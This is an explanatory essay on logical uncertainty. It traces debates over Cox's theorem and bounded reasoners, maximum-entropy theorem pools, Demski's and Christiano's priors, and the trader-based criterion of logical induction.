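Manfred returned to the subject in a series of posts in 2014. In one post, about an agent with unlimited time, Manfred imagines a robot that does logic by writing in a notebook. The robot first writes down the axioms, then adds whatever follows by modus ponens or modus tollens (from "if A then B" and not-B, infer not-A). Probabilities of 0 and 1 reproduce both rules. If P(B|A) = 1 and P(B) = 0, then P(A) = 0, which is modus tollens. Manfred concludes that there is one true probability distribution over mathematical statements, which assigns 1 to whatever follows from the axioms and 0 to its negation. A robot that bets on the last digit of some enormous prime at odds of one in four must therefore have violated the product rule.

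A commenter pointed out that this distribution covers only the sentences that the axioms prove or refute, and Manfred agreed. Mathematicians also want to bet on independent sentences, such as the consistency of arithmetic, and on whether P equals NP, which may be independent. The commenter thought that a theory of logical uncertainty might have to treat all these cases alike.

The next post starts from the fact that no real robot can prove everything. A robot that is unsure of its mathematics doesn't meet the conditions of Cox's and Savage's theorems. Manfred still wants to approximate the ideal robot that would meet them, but doesn't claim to have the one best way of doing so.

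The 2014 posts are hard to reconcile with the 2012 argument. In that argument, the agent kept the product rule and restricted implication so that it could be uncertain about a theorem without breaking any rule of probability. According to the 2014 posts, uncertainty about a theorem always breaks the product rule. That follows only if every implication in arithmetic still gives an equation the agent must obey, which contradicts step 5.

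When a reader asked which requirement an uncertain robot violates, Manfred answered with the example of a calculator. To work out 298 + 587, the calculator starts at 298 and adds 1 until it has done so 587 times and reaches 885. If we relabel its display to show probabilities, it starts with P(298 = 298) = 1, moves on to P(298 + 1 = 299) = 1, and arrives at P(298 + 587 = 885) = 1. An agent that gives the last equation a probability of 0.5 must at some point be certain of one equation but not the next. For example, it might be certain that 298 + 100 = 398 but not that 298 + 101 = 399, although it accepts that adding 1 to both sides keeps them equal.

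The example is persuasive because each step is so easy that stopping at any particular one looks arbitrary, but an agent with time for exactly 100 additions has a good reason to stop after the 100th. Anyone who tries to count to the trillionth prime in ten seconds also has to stop long before the end, though nobody needs to stop before the 587th addition. The reader was not convinced either, and replied that certainty about the axioms is "a million miles" from certainty about all their consequences.

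### What Cox's theorem requires

Manfred then argued that Cox's theorem requires logically equivalent statements to have the same probability. The axioms of arithmetic are logically equivalent to the axioms together with "298 + 587 = 885", so if the axioms are certain, that equation is too. The reader replied that Jaynes's version concerns equivalent states of *knowledge*, so someone who knows that x = 298 + 587 but not that x = 885 may give the two statements different probabilities. Manfred admitted to not being very sure where Jaynes's derivation uses the requirement, and recommended a more explicit derivation.

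Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, lists the requirements of Cox's theorem. One is that equivalent propositions have the same plausibility. Van Horn counts A and B as equivalent only if "A if and only if B" is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every row of its truth table. He notes in a footnote that this is decidable, unlike equivalence in first-order logic.

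Van Horn also allows an equation to be an atom. The equations "x = 298 + 587" and "x = 885" are then two different atoms with a four-row truth table. In two of the rows, one atom is true and the other is false, so they are not equivalent in Van Horn's sense and can have different probabilities under the theorem.

The requirement is that the agent be omniscient about "and", "or" and "not", but it can be uncertain about the rest of mathematics. Both sides had therefore described it slightly wrong. Manfred thought it covered everything that is logically equivalent, but facts about numbers lie outside it. It also isn't limited to equivalences the agent knows about, as the reader thought, because a tautology with 300 atoms counts even if nobody has noticed it. The imaginary agent of 2012 fits this description very well. The theorems in its pool enter Van Horn's system as part of what he calls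 a state of information, a summary of what the agent knows about its atoms and how they are related.

One could restate the theorem for a richer logic and count two sentences as equivalent whenever first-order logic proves them equivalent. The theorem would then be about agents that know much more, and Manfred's conclusion about 885 would follow. But anyone who wants to show that a bounded agent is irrational would then have to defend this stronger requirement, and could not rely on the plausibility of the weaker one.

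In another LessWrong discussion, a friend wants to arrange some pennies in a rectangle, which isn't worth trying if the number of pennies is prime. She counts 53, notices that this is odd, then that its digits do not add up to a multiple of three, and grows more confident each time that 53 is prime. Full implication rules out this gradual increase, because "there are 53 pennies" implies "the number of pennies is prime", so the second statement must be at least as probable as the first as soon as she has counted them. A participant who had taken the example to show a conflict with Jaynes's requirements later withdrew the claim, having found nothing in them that ruled out her gradual increase in confidence. Van Horn's definition also allows her to raise the probability in any number of stages, because it treats the two statements as separate atoms.

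*On Learning to Prove* (2019) constructs a probability distribution over logical statements that can be updated on evidence by Bayes' rule, without requiring logically equivalent statements to have the same probability. The construction is theoretical, because the memory it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of nested "for every" and "there is" quantifiers.

### Could another link break?

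Step 4 presents a choice between the product rule and implication. Manfred keeps the product rule because of Cox's theorem, but how well the theorem supports that choice is open to question. Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, examines several sets of assumptions that yield a theorem like Cox's and finds all of them rather strong and arguably not natural.

But giving up the product rule would not free the agent from omniscience. Suppose A is certain and implies B. By the translation in step 1, P(AB|C) = 1. B can be true with or without A, so by the sum rule B is at least as probable as AB, and is therefore certain. This argument does not use the product rule. An agent that wanted to keep every implication and still doubt some theorems would have to let a conjunction be more probable than one of its parts, which is much stranger to accept. Manfred's choice is therefore sound, but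 the post does not give the best reason for it.

Doubting the axioms doesn't help much either. The seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which describe addition and multiplication, are enough to prove the result of any particular calculation with whole numbers, including the last digit of the trillionth prime. If each axiom had a probability of only 0.99, all seven would be true with a probability of at least 0.93, so "it ends in 3" would also need a probability of at least 0.93, far above the sensible bettor's 1/4.

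A third possibility is to give statements in the blank region no probability, as Gaifman does, or to describe each with something other than a single number. Van Horn discusses theories that give each statement two numbers, one for how far the agent believes it and one for how far the agent doubts it. An agent that knew nothing about a statement could set both to zero. This arguably describes the robot's position more accurately before it has proved anything, but the robot still has to name a digit. As Van Horn points out, two-number theories lack the simple rule of maximising expected utility, so they would need another way to choose when the agent knows nothing.

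One alternative came from a commenter on the 2014 post about the notebook robot. Manfred had argued that a robot violates the product rule if it knows that it is raining and that P(wet outside | raining) = 1, but gives "it is wet outside" a probability of 0.5. The commenter objected that a robot that has not worked out the connection does not know that conditional probability. It should treat "if it is raining, it is wet outside" as a separate statement with its own probability, say 0.5. Given that it is raining, "it is wet outside" then also has a probability of 0.5, and the robot does not violate the product rule. When the robot finds a proof of the conditional, both probabilities rise to 1.

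This is close to what Garber had done in 1983 with an extra atom for "A implies B". Manfred replied that the commenter had mistranslated classical logic, because the conditional is just the truth table with "raining and not wet" crossed out. Another participant compared the proposal to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise accepts A and "if A then B" but refuses to accept B until Achilles writes down, as another premise, that B follows from those two. It then demands a further premise connecting all three to B, and so on forever. The usual reading is that reasoners must follow some rules without first accepting them as premises.

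The comparison is unfair because the commenter's robot was not unsure about modus ponens. The commenter assumed that it was certain of B given both A and "if A then B", and unsure only of the conditional. Much of the disagreement comes from the example. "Rain makes things wet" is naturally an axiom, and a robot that has it as an axiom should be certain of it. But the robot can be uncertain whether the axioms of arithmetic imply a final digit of 3, because that statement is not an axiom and the robot has not done the calculation that would establish it.

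The commenter's approach also lets the robot decide whether a proof is worth the time it would take. If the robot has a probability for each possible result of a calculation, it can estimate how much the calculation would improve its bet. Making that estimate was Savage's original difficulty. In the 2012 argument, the ten-second limit is set from outside, and the seven steps don't help the robot decide how to use the time or whether to stop after five seconds.

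The two approaches can be combined by treating C as the background information the agent actually has. The equation P(AB|C) = P(A|C) must hold if C contains the fact that A implies B. Otherwise, the probability axioms require it only if the connection is visible from "and", "or" and "not" alone. When the agent finds a proof that A implies B, the background changes from C to a larger C′, and the equation holds for C′. Manfred calls the restrictions in step 5 "ugly and nonlocal" because they make a rule of logic refer to a clock or a step counter. On this reading the rule refers to neither, and the clock only helps determine what the agent has been able to add to C.

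### Having no proof and having no information

Step 6 goes from "the agent cannot deduce anything more about this sentence" to "the sentence is just a string of symbols". The second claim follows from the earlier steps if it means only that the agent can use no further implications, but it is false, even for Manfred's own robot, if it means that the sentence has no connection with the world.

The robot likes cookies and has no preferences about prime numbers. Manfred worries that it might get stuck trying to compare the value of a world in which the trillionth prime ends in 1 with that of a world in which it ends in 7, since at most one of those worlds is possible. The robot can avoid this problem by evaluating its guesses instead of worlds. It knows that it gets a cookie if and only if the prime ends with the digit it names. If "it ends in 7" has a probability of 1/4, then naming 7 is worth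 a quarter of a cookie. The robot doesn't have to imagine different arithmetic, but it needs to know that this string determines whether it gets the cookie.

Step 7 is more doubtful, because an agent can know something about a sentence without having proved anything about it. Manfred had suggested that sentences of the form "for every x, Q(x)", where Q may be any formula, have far more ways to be false than to be true. A commenter replied that a certain fraction of formulas written at random will begin with something like "0 = 0 × (…)" and be true for every x, whatever is in the brackets. So the way a sentence is written is evidence about whether it is true. Manfred answered that the robot can't look inside statements when it assigns probabilities and sees only truth-values and relationships, but he conceded that being able to look inside would be so powerful that it was a good reason to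 upgrade the robot.

*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, a later post by Manfred, describes a proposal by Paul Christiano in which the string itself affects a sentence's probability before the agent has proved anything about it. The agent first chooses a limited pool of statements, since it cannot assign probabilities to all of them. It then imposes a weakened consistency condition that it can check quickly for any pair, such as the rule that adding a double negation to a sentence leaves its probability unchanged. Of the probability assignments that satisfy this condition, the agent chooses the one closest to a preliminary function that gives larger values to shorter sentences.

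The commenter who had pointed out that primes spread evenly over the four endings thought that the case of the primes made the proposal look better than it was, because the robot's even bets do well thanks to a theorem it has not proved. Other parts of mathematics have no such theorem. The commenter's example was the number of smooth structures on n-dimensional space, which are, roughly, the different ways of doing calculus on it. There is exactly one for every n except 4, and for n = 4 there are uncountably many. What should a robot guess for n = 4 if it has proved the result for every other dimension when its time runs out?

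Manfred answered that the robot would not extrapolate from the other dimensions to the fourth unless it could prove a theorem connecting them. That caution would prevent a confident mistake in this case, but the case is famous because it is so unusual, and a mathematician who never extrapolated would seldom know which conjecture to work on. Jaynes credits the mathematician George Pólya with showing that even pure mathematicians mostly use weaker forms of reasoning than deduction. They follow up analogies, and they become more confident in a conjecture when one of its consequences turns out to be true. The robot can gain confidence from a true consequence if its pool contains the implication, but it cannot use an analogy, because an analogy is not a theorem. Methods that learn from patterns among proved sentences came later.

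If a robot that has proved nothing about a sentence is to begin from complete ignorance, we must first say which relationships between its strings it knows. Van Horn calls complete ignorance a slippery concept and illustrates this with a question about life around the star Sirius. Someone who considers only "life" and "no life" and treats them equally will give life a probability of 1/2. Someone who treats "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" equally will give it 1/3. Van Horn sees no contradiction, because whoever wrote the second list knows that there can be no life without planets. In the same way, a robot that regards "it ends in 1", "it ends in 2" and so on as ten separate strings has not yet used the fact that they exclude one another.

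Evidence from observation is the clearest exception to step 7. Suppose that the robot gives each of the four endings a probability of 1/4, and then a program that is right 99% of the time reports that the trillionth prime ends in 3. When the program is wrong, it is equally likely to report any of the other three endings. By Bayes' rule, the probability of 3 should rise to

(0.25 × 0.99) / (0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.01/3) = 0.99

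A robot that used only its own proofs would keep its probability at 1/4 and give up an almost certain cookie. The report belongs in C with everything else the robot knows, but not in the theorem pool, because it doesn't prove anything about primes.

The reader who had questioned Manfred about Cox took this further, arguing that mathematical symbols are only marks on paper. The reader thought that asking whether a theorem is true means asking what some physical mechanism would do, such as a calculator working through a sum. A probability assigned before seeing the output then expresses ordinary uncertainty about a physical object, much as Hacking had suggested. Manfred also starts from the idea that a sentence the agent cannot work out is only a string, but the reader takes the string to describe a machine's output, so anything we know about the machine can count as evidence.

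## Choosing probabilities for unproved sentences, 2012 to 2014

The robot in Manfred's ten-second game uses maximum entropy for the sentences that its theorem pool leaves undefined. It chooses the probabilities with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the pool.

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. If the rows of a truth table have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, their entropy is

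H = −(p<sub>1</sub> log p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> log p<sub>2</sub> + …)

With logarithms to base 2, two rows at 0.5 each have an entropy of 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 have about 0.47. Entropy is highest when every row has the same probability. A theorem such as "A and B are not both true" gives some rows a probability of zero, and the surviving rows then share the total equally. So for a pool of and/or/not theorems, the rule amounts to counting:

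P(A) = (surviving rows in which A is true) / (all surviving rows)

### Three possible answers

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and exactly one is right. The robot doesn't know this at first and proves it in four stages.

| Latest theorem | Rows left | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
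| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If A is the right answer, two true theorems have cut its probability from 4/7 to 1/4. Part of this drop is a correction, because three mutually exclusive answers cannot all have a probability above one half. But after the third theorem, the robot gives B and C each twice the probability of A, only because it dealt with A's conflicts first. If it ran out of time at that point, it would bet on B or C for no good reason.

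The last theorem doesn't mention A, yet it raises A's probability from 1/4 to 1/3. The robot therefore has to look beyond theorems about A and keep track of every sentence that its theorems connect to A, directly or through other sentences. The order of the proofs doesn't affect the final probabilities, since the same theorems always leave the same rows.

The last digit of the trillionth prime gives ten atoms, "it ends in 0" to "it ends in 9", and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 rows. Before proving anything, the robot gives each digit a probability of 1/2. It can do this almost instantly, and a random guess already wins the cookie one time in ten. If the first thing it proves is that at least one of the ten sentences is true, this removes the row in which all of them are false and leaves 1,023, so each digit's probability becomes 512/1,023, or about 0.5005.

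The robot needs another 45 theorems, one for each pair of digits, to prove that no two digits can both be right. That leaves ten rows and gives each digit a probability of 1/10. Ruling out 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 leaves four rows, so the robot gives each remaining digit a probability of 1/4, as the sensible bettor does. Its probability for the true answer, 3, has gone from about 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.25, and a full calculation would raise it to 1.

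### General claims become less likely

The method does much worse with general claims. Let G be "for every x, Q(x)", where Q is a property that a calculation can check for any particular number. Suppose the robot has proved n conditionals, "if G then Q(1)", "if G then Q(2)" and so on, but none of the instances themselves. If G is true, all n instances must be true, which leaves one row. If G is false, the instances can be true or false in any combination, which leaves 2<sup>n</sup> rows. Therefore

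P(G) = 1 / (1 + 2<sup>n</sup>)

One conditional lowers the probability of G from 1/2 to 1/3, and ten lower it to 1/1,025, although the robot has found no evidence against G. Each instance the robot then proves removes half of the remaining rows in which G is false. After it has proved k of the n instances, the probability of G is 1 / (1 + 2<sup>n−k</sup>), so proving all n only brings the probability back to 1/2.

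More time can make the robot's probabilities worse. Proving "if G then Q(1,000)" takes one step of logic, but proving Q(1,000) takes a calculation, so the robot will usually prove conditionals faster than instances. A robot with ten conditionals and all ten instances gives G a probability of 1/2, while one with 100 conditionals and 90 instances gives it 1/1,025. A commenter on the 2012 post pointed out that the probability of G would go to zero as the time limit grew, even if every instance was provable. Manfred agreed, and said one would expect a robot that knew 3, 5 and 7 were prime to at least guess that all odd numbers were. This robot could check a million instances without a failure and still give the next one a probability of only 2/3 if it had proved the conditional for it, or 1/2 if it hadn't.

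The conditionals can link G to an unrelated sentence. Let Y be "298 + 587 = 885", and suppose the robot hasn't worked out the sum. Since Y is provable, "if G then Y" and "if not-G then Y" are both theorems. Proving only the first lowers P(G) to 1/3, and proving only the second raises it to 2/3. Someone who chose which theorems the robot saw could therefore raise or lower its confidence in G using irrelevant sums.

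*All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves a theorem about any computable probability distribution that updates on proofs in a certain natural way. For a wide variety of sentences, somebody who controls the order of the proofs can drive the probability up or down as far as they like, at any time, and so prevent it from ever settling. The theorem does not apply to a later prior (a set of starting probabilities), but a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* noted that, for swings of any given size, this prior can protect only finitely many sentences.

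### Conjunctions stored as atoms

Manfred conceded in 2012 that the robot might store "A and B" as a single atom, X, and give X a higher probability than A. This can happen if the robot hasn't yet proved how X is related to A and B. It starts by giving each of the three a probability of 1/2. If it then proves "if A then D" for some other atom D, the probability of A drops to 1/3 while that of X stays at 1/2. The robot would now pay 50 pence for a £1 ticket on X and sell a £1 ticket on A for 34 pence. Because X implies A, it would lose at least 16 pence on the two trades whatever happens.

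The conflict disappears once the robot proves that X is true exactly when A and B are both true. Six rows remain. A is true in two of them and X in one, so A has a probability of 1/3 and X has 1/6. But the robot could lose its money before it finds that proof.

Another commenter asked whether choosing different atoms would change the answers. Manfred replied that all the atoms already exist and only the theorems make a difference. That is correct for the imaginary agent, which deals with every sentence at once, but a real robot has to choose a few sentences to store. If it stores only A and X and proves "if X then A", three rows remain and A has a probability of 2/3. If it also stores B, it can prove exactly how X is made up, a theorem it could not state without B, and A's probability is then 1/2.

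### The cost of counting

The robot has to solve a satisfiability problem to find out whether a sentence's probability is above zero. To find the probability itself, it must count the surviving rows, which is generally harder.

Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting rows can be hard even when finding one is trivial. For example, if every theorem in the pool has the form "A and B are not both true", the row in which every atom is false survives. But nobody knows a method that quickly counts all the surviving rows for every such pool, and such a method would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

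If no theorem connects two groups of atoms, the robot can count each group separately. A hundred unconnected groups of three atoms need only 800 rows between them. The robot can also estimate the proportion from random rows, but this works badly when few rows survive. If exactly one of ten digits is right, about one random row in 100 survives. With 300 possible answers, only 300 rows in 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> survive. The robot can simply list the answers in that case, but there may be no such shortcut for a pool with many connections between atoms.

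*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* argues against requiring full consistency about "and", "or" and "not", because this would rule out uncertainty about hard cases of 3-SAT, which people do have. It instead proposes applying only consistency checks that finish within a known time, and learning from experience which checks to trust.

### Demski's random theories

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), builds a theory at random instead of counting rows:

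1. Generate a sentence symbol by symbol, choosing each symbol at random with fixed probabilities. A long sentence requires more choices, so any particular long sentence is less likely to come up.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, and discard it otherwise.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among those kept. Suppose the process can generate only three sentences, exactly one of which must be true, and generates them with chances in the ratio 2:1:1 because the first is shorter. Whichever comes up first excludes the other two, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whereas maximum entropy would give each 1/3.

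The prior covers every sentence of first-order logic, including independent ones, and Demski proves that it obeys the rules of probability. A provable sentence can never contradict the sentences already kept, so the process is certain to keep it eventually, which gives it probability 1. A refutable sentence contradicts itself and has probability 0. If A implies B, anything that contradicts B also contradicts A. Once the process has kept A, it therefore cannot exclude B, so B is at least as probable as A. A similar argument gives the addition rule.

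The prior is therefore logically omniscient, so no machine can calculate it exactly. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, running the exact process would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program stops.

A second theorem shows how a computer can approximate P(A). The computer builds random theories one after another, adding sentences to each until it adds A or not-A. After adding each sentence, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time, and it raises the limit with each new theory. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so the computer misses inconsistent theories less and less often, and the share of theories that end with A approaches P(A).

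If the computer stops early, it treats a theorem with an undiscovered proof like any other unproved sentence, and judges it by how well it fits the evidence. Demski expects the probability of a general claim to tend to rise as more of its instances turn out to be true, though making this precise would take further assumptions. A simplified calculation illustrates why. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the process keeps G near the beginning, and that otherwise each instance is true or false like the toss of a coin. After ten true instances, the probability of G is

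0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 2<sup>−10</sup>) ≈ 0.91

Manfred's robot would assign a probability of 1/2 or lower. The difference is that G starts with a share of the probability that doesn't shrink when the agent notices more of its consequences. In the truth table, G is true in only one row, and the number of rows where it is false doubles with each new conditional.

Under Demski's prior, however, the probability of G does not approach 1 as the number of confirmed instances grows without limit. First-order logic allows a theory in which Q is true of 0, 1, 2 and every other number one could write down, but false of something else. Some random theories are like this, and checking instances never rules them out. But any computable method that always makes such probabilities approach 1 must make the probability of some other true sentence approach 0.

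The approximation theorem also guarantees little to an agent that has to act soon. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that a method can give a theorem any probabilities until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and still converge to a coherent prior. Such a method could assign 99% probability throughout the ten-second game to the claim that the trillionth prime ends in 7. Their modified version draws random programs that output lists of sentences, instead of drawing single sentences. If some fast program can list a series of theorems, the modified version's probabilities for them approach 1 as the series goes on, even if their proofs become far too long to find.

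### Christiano's weaker consistency

In 2014 Paul Christiano, then a student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a method that gave up full consistency in order to run in a reasonable time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, released the proposal. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes it as an algorithm for giving probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. The main difficulty was relaxing consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences.

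In the simplified version in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, the agent looks for probabilities close to a function that favours short sentences. It judges closeness by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. Even with this preference, the agent gives a long sentence a probability of 1/2 if it knows nothing else about it, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. Length matters when there are several alternatives of different lengths.

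Demski's prior assigns a probability to every sentence and is fully coherent, but only in a limit that no agent reaches. Christiano's method handles only a chosen set of sentences, and its simplified version uses a quick check that compares them two at a time, so it can miss a conflict among three.

Christiano's agent can also learn mathematics from observation. MIRI describes mathematical theories in this framework as hidden structure that constrains what we observe, so a calculator's display can be evidence about a sum.

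### Why should short sentences be more probable?

Demski took the preference for short sentences from algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction in which an output's probability is the chance that a universal computer produces it when fed random bits. Short programs come up more often, so simple patterns start with more probability. The resulting prior is attractive because it needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach any conclusion that another computable prior would reach. Demski conjectures a weaker relation between the logical prior and a variant of the algorithmic prior, in which either might need some constant multiple of the evidence the other needs.

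One could not use the original prior unchanged on a list of truth-values, because it would treat them as unrelated bits. Even after A was accepted, it would still give not-A some probability.

There is also a purely mathematical reason, which is that the chances of generating infinitely many sentences must add up to 1, so most of them have to be tiny. In an online discussion of Demski's prior, one commenter suspected that this was the only reason, and proposed that an agent with a finite list could choose sentences from it with equal chances. Another participant replied that this would defeat the purpose, because the agent would then have no preference for simpler theories.

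That reply seems right about learning, since Manfred's robot weights all rows equally and cannot generalise from a million successes. But it isn't evidence that short sentences are more often true. A sentence and its negation are almost the same length, and one of them is false. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* accepts that the preference is essential for guarantees about learning, but asks what information justifies treating longer sentences as less likely. The best defence is that an agent must favour some patterns to learn anything, and simple ones are a reasonable choice.

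### When 90% of the instances are true

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano raised a problem that this preference creates. Hahn describes it in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* for a mathematician who keeps only a finite set of sentences in mind. As in Gaifman's proposal, two equivalent sentences need to have the same probability only if their equivalence can be proved using only sentences in the set.

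Workshop participants wanted a prior that an agent could compute and update quickly, and whose probabilities would converge as the set grew. They also wanted every sentence that isn't ruled out to have a probability of at least 2<sup>−length</sup>, so that no possible truth starts with a negligible probability. If the agent learns that 90% of a long series of sentences are true, it should give any particular one a probability of about 0.9, unless logical constraints require a different value. Hahn finds that Demski's prior converges and meets the minimum, but would be difficult to compute quickly and doesn't meet the 90% condition.

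Let φ(1), φ(2), ... be sentences with no logical connection to one another. Suppose the agent learns that exactly 90% of the first 10<sup>100</sup> are true, without learning which. In Hahn's account, the random process assigns true or false to each sentence it reaches by a fair coin toss. After about 2 × 10<sup>99</sup> tosses it has made 10<sup>99</sup> of the sentences false, which is all that the 90% figure permits, so it must make the remaining 8 × 10<sup>99</sup> true. The average probability is the correct 0.9, since a fifth of the sentences get 0.5 and the other four-fifths get 1.

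The problem is that the process tends to reach short sentences first. As a result, the agent gives φ(1) a probability of about 0.5, though it is nearly certain of φ(n) for most hundred-digit numbers n. It also gives about 0.5 to φ(c), where c is the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of π × 7<sup>7<sup>7<sup>7</sup></sup></sup>. The agent suspects that c is an exception because c has a short description, even though nothing connects c with φ.

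A commenter objected that the example applies the 90% figure in the wrong way. Let q be the sentence "exactly one of the atoms a, b and c is true". If a coin toss decides whether a is true, and b and c are then chosen to make q true, the probability of a is 1/2. Under Bayes' rule, the eight truth-table rows start out equally likely and only the three in which q is true remain, so the probability of a is 1/3.

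The reply was that q is itself a sentence, so the random process must settle it too. Suppose the process settles a first, then q, then b and c. Whether a is true or false, q is still possible, so a second coin toss decides q. Among the theories in which q is true, a is true in half, and b and c are true in a quarter each, so Bayes' rule also gives 1/2 for a. The commenter's 1/3 is correct if the process reaches q last, but a short statement of the 90% figure would come up before most of the sentences it describes.

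Another defence was that the 90% figure would favour simple theories that fit it, such as "φ is true of every number not divisible by 10". This helps if the series has a simple pattern. If the exceptions are effectively random, no simple rule describes them, and sentences with short descriptions may still get probabilities nearer to 0.5.

Hahn thinks the most promising idea is to have the agent learn instead that a sentence chosen from the series, with short ones more likely to be chosen, has a 90% chance of being true. The process could then no longer use up the exceptions on short sentences. But the language has no symbols for the chances with which the process picks its sentences, so one would have to add them and extend the definition of coherence.

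Garrabrant and colleagues had a similar problem with their modified version of Demski's prior. They had no reason to expect it to assign a 10% probability to the statement that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is 7. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), logical inductors do learn such frequencies for digits that are too hard to predict.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates the problem of respecting the logical relations between claims from the problem of learning how often similar claims are true. Maximum entropy over a theorem pool solves the first but takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't attempt the second. An agent that uses frequencies also has to decide which claims are similar. "The trillionth prime ends in 3" could be grouped with claims about the last digits of large primes, about a quarter of which are true, or with claims about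 the last digits of large numbers in general, a tenth of which are true.

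## Predicting theorems before they are proved, 2016 to 2026

A market could determine whether the claim that the trillionth prime ends in 3 should have a probability of 10% or 25%. Suppose somebody buys and sells tickets on many such claims for 10 pence each, and a ticket pays £1 if its claim is true. A trader who knows that large primes end equally often in 1, 3, 7 and 9 will make an average profit of 15 pence on each ticket bought at that price, and will keep buying until the price reaches 25 pence.

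*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a theory of reasoning that treats an agent's probabilities as prices at which the agent must both buy and sell. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

Earlier methods had each solved part of the problem. An algorithm that Garrabrant and others published in 2015 learned frequencies. Its test case was a series of numbers far too large to calculate, whose first digit should be 1 about 30.1% of the time. Inductive coherence, from 2016, dealt with logical relations. For example, in a series of triples where exactly one of the three sentences is provably true, the three probabilities must approach a total of 1. Every logical inductor both meets this requirement and learns frequencies.

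*Logical Induction* begins with the Riemann hypothesis, as a conjecture that students of mathematics were unsure about despite considerable evidence for it. Until the Lean proof of November 2026 settled the question, mathematicians had to judge the hypothesis on evidence that fell short of proof, which is the kind of judgement the theory is meant for.

### Prices, proofs and traders

Each day, a *deductive process* adds theorems to the agent's pool. The process could be a program that searches for proofs, or a community of mathematicians who submit proofs for a computer to check. In the standard example, the pool on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent then sets a price between £0 and £1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

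Nobody may ever find out whether a sentence is true, so the theory values a trader's shares with a truth table like the one Manfred's robot uses. Its atoms are equations and other simple statements about particular numbers, along with sentences that begin with "there is". On any day, the surviving rows are those in which every theorem in the pool is true. Each surviving row gives the trader's cash and shares a definite total value. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken over all days and all surviving rows, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

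*Logical Induction* gives an example in which "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 pence and ten of B at 30 pence, for £5 in total. At first, both sentences may be false in some surviving row, where the trader has lost the £5. Once "A or B" enters the pool, at least one of them is true in every surviving row, so the shares are worth at least £10. The trader is then at least £5 ahead, although nobody will ever prove either sentence. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this every day.

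*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when somebody found a proof, their prices would measure provability. Hacking's payoff rule had a similar problem. With truth-table valuation, in every row either a sentence or its negation is true, so traders will push the two prices towards a total of £1. A sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted can also keep a price above zero.

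An efficient trader can produce its orders for day n in a number of steps at most polynomial in n. This limit answers an old objection to Dutch books, that a bookmaker can always beat the agent by knowing more logic. The bookmaker may still know logical facts that the agent does not, but only those the bookmaker can work out or store within the limit. The standard is also stricter than Hacking's, because a logical inductor must withstand every efficient trader, including those that have noticed an incoherence the inductor has missed.

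### A trader that finds a pattern

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each n, let S<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Anyone can prove S<sub>n</sub> by running the program, but this takes so long that the proof does not reach the pool until day 2<sup>n</sup>. Suppose also that the agent prices each S<sub>n</sub> at 50 pence until the proof arrives.

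A trader can exploit these prices by buying one share at a time. On day 1 it buys a share of S<sub>1</sub>. When S<sub>1</sub> is proved, the share is worth £1, and the trader buys a share of S<sub>n</sub>, where n is the current day.

| Day of purchase | Sentence | Price | Day the proof arrives | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S<sub>1</sub> | 50p | 2 | £0.50 |
| 2 | S<sub>2</sub> | 50p | 4 | £1.00 |
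| 4 | S<sub>4</sub> | 50p | 16 | £1.50 |
| 16 | S<sub>16</sub> | 50p | 65,536 | £2.00 |

The trader never risks more than its first 50 pence, and its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the prices. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing these sentences at 50 pence. The same argument works for 90 pence or 99 pence, with a smaller profit each time, so the price of S<sub>n</sub> on day n must approach £1.

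But the profits come extremely slowly. The trader buys its fifth share on day 65,536 and has to wait until day 2<sup>65,536</sup>, a number with 19,729 digits, for the proof. The criterion requires the agent to correct this mistake eventually, but it doesn't limit how long that may take.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The agent has to choose prices knowing that the traders will respond to them. This can fail if a sentence refers to its own price. Let X be "the price of X today is below 50 pence". At 40 pence, X is true and a share is worth £1, while at 60 pence, X is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 pence, and sold one at any other price, would always profit.

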